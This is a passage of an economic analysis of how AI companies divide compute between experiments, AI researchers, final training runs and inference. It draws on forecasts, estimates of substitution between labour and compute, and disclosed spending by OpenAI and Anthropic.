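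The ratio of researcher compute to experiment compute rises from 0.25 in 2024 to 0.67 in 2026, then falls to 0.17 by late 2027. This matches the table above when $s$ is below 1. Dean doesn't use the substitution formula, but his numbers for 2027 would fit $s = 0.6$ if AI researchers became 10 times as productive per unit of compute during the year, and $s = 0.8$ if they became 100 times as productive (own arithmetic).

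These values are hard to reconcile with the forecast's estimate that AI will be speeding up AI research 2,000-fold by the end of 2027. If labour and experiments are equally important at the start, unlimited labour with a fixed amount of experiment compute can speed up research at most 2.8-fold at $s = 0.6$ and 16-fold at $s = 0.8$. Experiment compute also grows about fivefold during 2027, but that still leaves most of the speed-up unexplained (own arithmetic). The forecast makes sense only if AI researchers also get far more out of each experiment.

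Dean calls this part of his forecast "exploratory and uncertain". It seems more useful as an argument for giving experiments most of the extra research compute than as a prediction of exact shares.

### Coding, research taste and the later model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the group's earlier models for AI 2027. It separates two kinds of research labour. Coding lets a laboratory carry out experiments faster. "Research taste" is the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The model divides progress into three stages:

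- In the first, AI learns to do all of a laboratory's coding.
- In the second, its research taste reaches the level of the best human researcher, and it can do all the research.
- In the third, it keeps improving until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of ways to improve without more compute.

The split between experiments and inference is an assumption about how AI companies behave and is not optimised in the model. The model still shows how the value of each use changes. In the first stage, more coding labour is very useful. In the second, progress depends partly on how much a shortage of experiment compute slows the laboratory. By the third, further coding improvements matter less and less because the laboratory can already write code for more experiments than it can run.

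The modellers are very unsure how severe this bottleneck is. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to 201-fold. If coding and experiments start out equally important, the ends of this interval correspond to $s = 0.5$ and $s = 0.88$. After a 100-fold gain in coding labour per unit of compute, the best share of research compute for AI coders would then be between 9% and 37% (own arithmetic).

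Better taste, by contrast, makes each experiment more valuable. If labour per unit of compute rises by a factor $e$ and the value of an experiment rises by a factor $x$, the ratio of researcher to experiment compute changes by $(e/x)^{s-1}$. With $s = 0.5$, $e = 100$ and $x = 10$, the AI researchers' share of compute falls from 50% to 24%, whereas it would fall to 9% if taste didn't improve. If both improve 100-fold, the split stays even and research rises 100-fold (own arithmetic). So when $s$ is below 1, automating coding shifts compute towards experiments, and automating taste can shift some of it back.

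In the fastest takeoffs that the AI Futures Project simulates, improvements in taste alone usually make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last. This happens when taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

The model also leaves out the option for AI researchers to work on problems that need a lot of thought and few experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gives this as one of his two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts. The other is that AI could automate chip production and the wider economy. He gives a 60% probability that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within three years, compared with 43% in the model.

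### Can research labour replace experiments?

In 2025 researchers argued about whether limited compute would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Tom Davidson thought that $s$ should be above about 0.83 in a simple formula like the one above. With a 100-fold gain in research labour per unit of compute, that would give AI researchers at least 32% of a research budget that was initially split evenly (own arithmetic). But he acknowledged that his argument was weaker if progress depended on how many near-frontier-size experiments a laboratory could run.

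Another objection was that the answer depends on whether laboratories are currently short of labour or experiment compute. At $s = 0.5$, unlimited labour with a fixed amount of experiment compute doubles research output if labour and experiments currently matter equally. If 90% of the benefit from expanding both comes from labour, output rises tenfold (own arithmetic). A low $s$ doesn't by itself rule out a large speed-up, but it does limit how long one can last.

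Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $s$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily replace people with compute should buy much more compute per employee. They compared the price of compute relative to wages with the amount of compute per employee across 27 firm-years and estimated $s$ at 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily.

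They then measured experiments relative to the size of the laboratory's main training runs. A FLOP got cheaper over the period, but training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Laboratories still spent a growing fraction of their research money on compute, which suggests they couldn't avoid these experiments. With this measure, the estimate of $s$ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $s$ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

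| Version | Estimate of $s$ | Rough 95% range | Share for AI researchers after a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 1.3 to 3.9 | 79% to nearly 100% |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0 to 0.7 | 1% to 22% |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations. They use the larger of the paper's two error estimates, cut off impossible negative values, and start from an even split. The ranges don't overlap, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice between the two versions.

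Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version, but they note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it changed completely. That favours the second version, but its data are worse. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-size experiments that a laboratory could run, so the second estimate, judging from their equations, measures how headcount moved with relative prices at a given scale of training. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

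Whitfill and Wu show why it matters for a software intelligence explosion whether $s$ is below or above 1. If $s$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Progress can then explode only if each improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier to find, by enough that a fixed research effort would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused one. If $s$ is above 1, AI labour can keep research effort growing, and an explosion requires only that this growth outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

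The evidence seems to lean towards $s$ below 1 for work on frontier models, but not by much. It also comes from human researchers, before AI contributed much to their work. AI workers that could predict the results of large experiments from much smaller ones might be able to replace experiments in ways people couldn't.

### How the split affects acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues reviewed this evidence a year later and still called it inconclusive. Their approach doesn't require the full formula for research. If a laboratory chooses its inputs well, each input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which 1% more of that input would raise research effort. This extends the principle of equal gain per FLOP to salaries. Researchers could therefore use a laboratory's accounts to estimate how much the laboratory thinks additional AI labour would help.

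Cunningham and colleagues use this to ask under what conditions AI progress could keep accelerating without more human staff or compute. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. Progress would keep accelerating in this way if each additional ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to grow.

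Their model also links the 15% threshold to the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. In it, an extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies of the AI, a range they derive from Villalobos and Atkinson's work. Multiplying this percentage by that share gives the effect on research effort. To reach the threshold, the share would have to be at least 51% at the top of the range and more than 100% at the bottom (own arithmetic).

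In Dean's forecast for late 2027, AI researchers get 15% of the compute spent on researchers and experiments (6 of every 41 units). At that share, one ECI point would raise research effort by only 2–4% if compute were the only cost (own arithmetic). When $s$ is below 1, the best share for AI researchers eventually falls as they get better, and so does the benefit of improving them further. This calculation treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies, so it would miss most of the benefit if better AI researchers also chose better experiments.

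Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI, but some signs suggest it has grown quickly. According to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a family of models, the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started below 1%, but the announcement doesn't give its current level. Willison (2026) describes a later OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about \$600 in late August.

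We can't tell from this growth whether $s$ is above or below 1, because a laboratory should start running more AI researchers once they become useful under any of the values of $s$ in the table above. OpenAI also says that these usage figures don't measure research progress by themselves.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration a very loose first draft. They don't think the evidence for any single bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

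### What would raise or lower the share for AI researchers

The most direct way to measure $s$ would be for a laboratory to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, and note that using AI labour would make the experiment cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

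Doubling the labour may be too small a change to be informative, though. If labour and experiments start out equally important, twice the labour raises research effort by 33% at $s = 0.5$ and by 46% at $s = 2$, a difference few managers could detect. Ten times the labour raises it 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold respectively (own arithmetic), which is much easier to notice. If the result were closer to 4.3-fold, the laboratory should give AI researchers a growing share of its research compute.

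Evidence that small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones would also strengthen the case for running AI researchers, especially if the AIs were better than people at making such predictions. Evidence that much of the remaining progress comes from work that takes little compute to check would strengthen it too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with tasks such as making inference efficient than with designing new model architectures, where checking an idea takes more compute.

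Some of these easy improvements are limited. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. The compute needed for training may also be the sum of two parts, so nearly eliminating one would still leave the other. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. If returns drop sharply once the easy improvements are gone, a laboratory should run fewer AI researchers and use the compute for experiments or training.

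If new algorithms worked only at large scale, that would favour final training runs over both kinds of research compute. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a limit set by training compute. Beyond that limit, more research adds nothing until the laboratory can train a larger model. In practice, the value of new algorithms probably depends much less on scale.

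## Comparing the rules with what AI companies spend

Leading AI developers don't publish how many FLOP they use for training and for running their models. Outsiders have to estimate the split from token counts, leaked budgets and, since October 2026, the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing.

### A rough check from token counts

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued for a roughly equal split in early 2024. He started from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, so one training run took as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. By this estimate, training took about 45% of the total, which implies an exchange rate of $c = 0.8$ (own arithmetic).

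Erdil calls this analysis naive because it ignores differences between the models OpenAI was serving. If the average request went to a model a third the size of the one in training, training's share would be 71%. If OpenAI instead did two such training runs a year, training's share would be about 62% (own arithmetic). The check also leaves out experiments, which were the largest item in OpenAI's budget for that year.

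### What OpenAI and Anthropic spent

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors that September, which The Information and The New York Times reported. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. They give \$3 billion for training, \$1.8 billion for inference, and \$1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes this means two years, so that OpenAI used \$2 billion of research compute in 2024 and its total research and development (R&D) compute was \$5 billion. The total would be \$7 billion if the amortisation were over four years, and \$4 billion if only the \$1 billion charge were counted. R&D's share of compute spending is 74% on Epoch AI's assumption and between 69% and 80% on the others (own arithmetic).

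Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2025 as \$16.3 billion, about half of which (\$8 billion) went to R&D. The total looks fairly solid, because Epoch AI converted it into the equivalent of 1.64 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of the year, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity gave a similar 1.74 million. But this agreement doesn't test the split between R&D and inference. For 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the compute bill at \$50 billion in his testimony, but that total doesn't show how much is for training.

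The Information also reported the first 2025 figures for Anthropic, which were \$4.1 billion for training and a 40% gross margin on \$4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch AI takes the training figure to mean all R&D compute, and the margin implies \$2.7 billion for inference. Anthropic's prospectus later put total compute spending for the year at \$7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about 7% more than the earlier training and inference figures combined.

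The prospectus also allows a more direct estimate for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate for free use of Claude from total compute spending. The remainder is a lower estimate for training, research and internal use. The table counts free use as inference. Its last column divides R&D spending by inference spending, which gives the exchange rate at which the split would be optimal under the rule $q = c/(1+c)$. The shares and exchange rates are this report's own calculations.

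| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share | Implied $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | \$5.0 billion | \$1.8 billion | 74% | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About \$8 billion | About \$8.3 billion | 49% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | \$4.1 billion | \$2.7 billion | 60% | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least \$1.2 billion | \$1.1 billion | 51% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least \$5.9 billion | \$3.0 billion | 66% | 2.0 |

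The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent \$9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than it spent in the whole first half of the year, but the report doesn't break the amount down by use.

Other developers disclose much less. SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, reported that its infrastructure and cloud costs for AI rose in 2025 by \$1.44 billion for R&D and \$412 million for serving users. R&D accounted for 78% of the increase (own arithmetic), but these figures exclude depreciation of SpaceX's own chips and include the social network X. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind has something like a million H100-equivalents for R&D, out of about 1.6 million in total. This estimate is based partly on a line in Alphabet's accounts that also covers legal and philanthropic costs,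 so it is very weak evidence about the split.

### Final training runs are a small part of research

Most R&D compute doesn't go into the models that companies release. To estimate what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, Epoch AI added up the cost of those runs for models released between about April 2024 and March 2025, since models come out some months after the company pays for training. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the likely size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price (\$1.50 to \$3 per chip-hour). Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives about \$390 million (own arithmetic). For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the training FLOP and converted them to dollars.

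Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied the same method to two Chinese developers that had published their R&D compute costs when they went public. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Excluding the final runs for MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes those models' research costs.

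The similarity is notable because OpenAI's R&D compute budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the others'. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu don't think estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, can settle the question. The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, basic research, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

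### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 shows that final runs can be a misleading measure of investment in training. It was the first numbered GPT model that probably took less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this to the methods behind reasoning models, which made post-training, the training that follows the main run on text (pre-training), far more productive. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a given level of performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

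In its illustration, a model with \$200 million of pre-training and \$2 million of ordinary post-training performs as well as one with \$20 million of pre-training and \$2 million of the new kind of post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure from limited data and varies by benchmark.

This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. According to Epoch AI, doing so would have taken more time, experiments and high-quality training data than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result in August 2025.

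OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew in the same period, from about \$5 billion in 2024 to a projected \$9 billion in 2025 (the later estimate for 2025 is \$8 billion). Looking only at final runs would therefore wrongly suggest that OpenAI had moved away from training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again, because post-training would soon be too large to scale up cheaply.

### What the accounts can hide

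A developer that wants the most output for its money should make the ratio of training spending to inference spending equal to $c$, even if a FLOP costs more in one use than in the other (own arithmetic, from the same equal-gain argument as before). Spending is therefore the right measure for the last column of the table, but the split in spending can differ from the split in FLOP. If an inference FLOP cost OpenAI three times as much as an R&D FLOP in 2025, its even split in dollars would have put about 75% of its FLOP into R&D.

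Utilization also differs within R&D. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips wait between runs. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, final runs would account for 17% of OpenAI's R&D FLOP rather than 9.6% (own arithmetic). Reinforcement learning is also less efficient than pre-training, but it is uncertain by how much. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much at the middle of the appendix range as at the middle of the main-text range.

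Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and developers also run large models to write training data for smaller ones. Both serve training, but a company's engineers might well log them as inference. If OpenAI used 20% of its compute in 2025 to generate training data, as in Dean's forecast, counting that compute as inference would lower its R&D share from 49% to 29%, and the implied $c$ from 1.0 to 0.4 (own arithmetic).

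Anthropic's R&D costs include its own staff's use of Claude. The compute an AI worker uses to write code for an experiment belongs with training, because it helps produce the next model's weights, but the compute it uses to draft a sales presentation doesn't. Tom's Hardware couldn't separate the two. If a fifth of the \$5.9 billion for the first half of 2026 were ordinary office use, the implied $c$ would drop from 2.0 to 1.1 (own arithmetic).

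Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the two developers account for this differently. Anthropic pays for the compute and books all of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI models and didn't pay for the compute, so its inference spending excludes that compute. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft used about a quarter as much compute to run OpenAI models for its customers as OpenAI used in total. Adding the same proportion to OpenAI's 2025 spending would lower the R&D share to 39% and the implied $c$ to about 0.65 (own arithmetic). Any comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic should adjust for this difference, but nobody outside the companies can do so precisely.

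### OpenAI's 2024 budget under the rule

OpenAI's 2024 budget is the only one here with estimates for inference, final runs and other research. All the calculations in this part are own arithmetic. Suppose first that only final runs count as training. They cost 9.6% of \$5 billion, or \$0.48 billion, so

$$c = \frac{0.48}{1.8} = 0.27, \qquad q = \frac{0.27}{1.27} = 21\%.$$

If all R&D compute counts as training,

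$$c = \frac{5.0}{1.8} = 2.8, \qquad q = \frac{2.8}{3.8} = 74\%.$$

The two answers differ by a factor of ten, and parity ($c = 1$) lies between them. Reaching parity requires counting the final runs plus about 29% of the other research. Most of the measured exchange rates discussed earlier were between about 0.6 and 2, so neither answer fits them well. Counting only final runs would fit even less well in 2025, when $c$ would be about 0.06 if OpenAI's final runs cost no more than in 2024.

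Compute spent on experiments should be counted separately from compute spent on final runs, because experiments improve the algorithms, and better algorithms can make inference more efficient too. Suppose that $c = 1$ and that 1% more research raises the efficiency of both training and inference by 1%, in line with Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the return to research. The best split is then 25% for final runs, 50% for other research and 25% for inference, compared with OpenAI's 7%, 66% and 26%.

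So a company can use equal amounts of compute for final runs and inference while still putting three quarters of all its compute into R&D. The match for inference is very close, but I wouldn't read much into it, since the same calculation also gives 25% for 2025, when inference took about half. OpenAI used far less compute on final runs than this calculation recommends. One likely reason is that good algorithms stay useful for longer than the weights from any one run.

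Accounting for growth also changes the result. The earlier formula sets the training share at 75% when $c = 1$, for a developer whose compute quadruples each year, whose trained capability loses nine tenths of its value each year, and whose discount rate is 0.3. Applied to all R&D compute, that formula implies $c = 0.96$ for OpenAI in 2024 and 0.5 in 2025. Anthropic's figures give 0.5 for the first half of 2025 and 0.8 for the first half of 2026. So 2024, which looks like OpenAI's least balanced year under the simple rule, looks almost exactly like parity under the growth formula.

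These figures therefore can't confirm or refute that $c$ is 1. If research counts as training, they do fit Epoch AI's weaker prediction that neither use should exceed the other by a factor of ten, but so would a wide range of splits.

### Other explanations for the split

With a constant exchange rate, the one-period rule predicts that R&D's share of spending will stay constant. But OpenAI's R&D share fell from 74% to 49% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 51% to 66%. The two companies use similar technology, so it's hard to see how changes in $c$ could have moved their R&D shares in opposite directions. Their circumstances or accounting probably explain more of the movement.

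For OpenAI, the need to serve paying customers is a plausible explanation. Its inference spending rose about 4.6-fold between 2024 and 2025, while R&D compute rose 1.6-fold (own arithmetic). Revenue rose from about \$3.7 billion to \$13.07 billion. The latter figure comes from reportedly audited accounts that leaked to the press, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, treats them as reported rather than filed. OpenAI has promised its product to around a billion users and can't easily turn them away to free up chips for experiments.

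The same explanation doesn't fit Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, but its cost of serving paying customers was only 2.3 times as high. Anthropic earned about \$6.80 for each dollar it spent serving them, up from \$1.14 a year earlier (own arithmetic), so revenue could pay for much more research. Under the earlier affordability rule, revenue could have covered all of Anthropic's compute with up to 12% of it going to training in the first half of 2025, and up to 85% in the first half of 2026.

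Investors paid for the difference in 2025, when Anthropic put at least 51% of its compute spending into R&D. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026. A shortage of investor money doesn't seem to be limiting Anthropic now. The company held about \$132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at \$70 to \$78 each, which would raise another \$56 to \$63 billion before fees (own arithmetic).

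Some of the AI companies' investors are also their suppliers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Close to half of OpenAI's reported \$34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. The prices these close partners agree on may not be market prices, which is another reason to be careful with ratios of dollar spending.

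A shortage of chips is the most interesting explanation, because it forces a company to choose between uses for them. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It buys most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't quickly add chips when demand is higher than expected. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, which is essentially what the equal-gain argument assumes.

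If that description is right, Anthropic was leaving customers unserved while it gave two thirds of its compute to R&D, even though serving brought in \$6.80 per dollar. It must have expected the last dollar of research to be worth at least as much as the sales it gave up. Those lost sales make this better evidence about the value of research than the split alone. But \$6.80 is an average, and the customers it turned away may have brought in less, or may have wanted capacity only at busy hours. In the third quarter Anthropic rented \$5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, which suggests it preferred expensive chips to a smaller research budget or longer queues. Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split.
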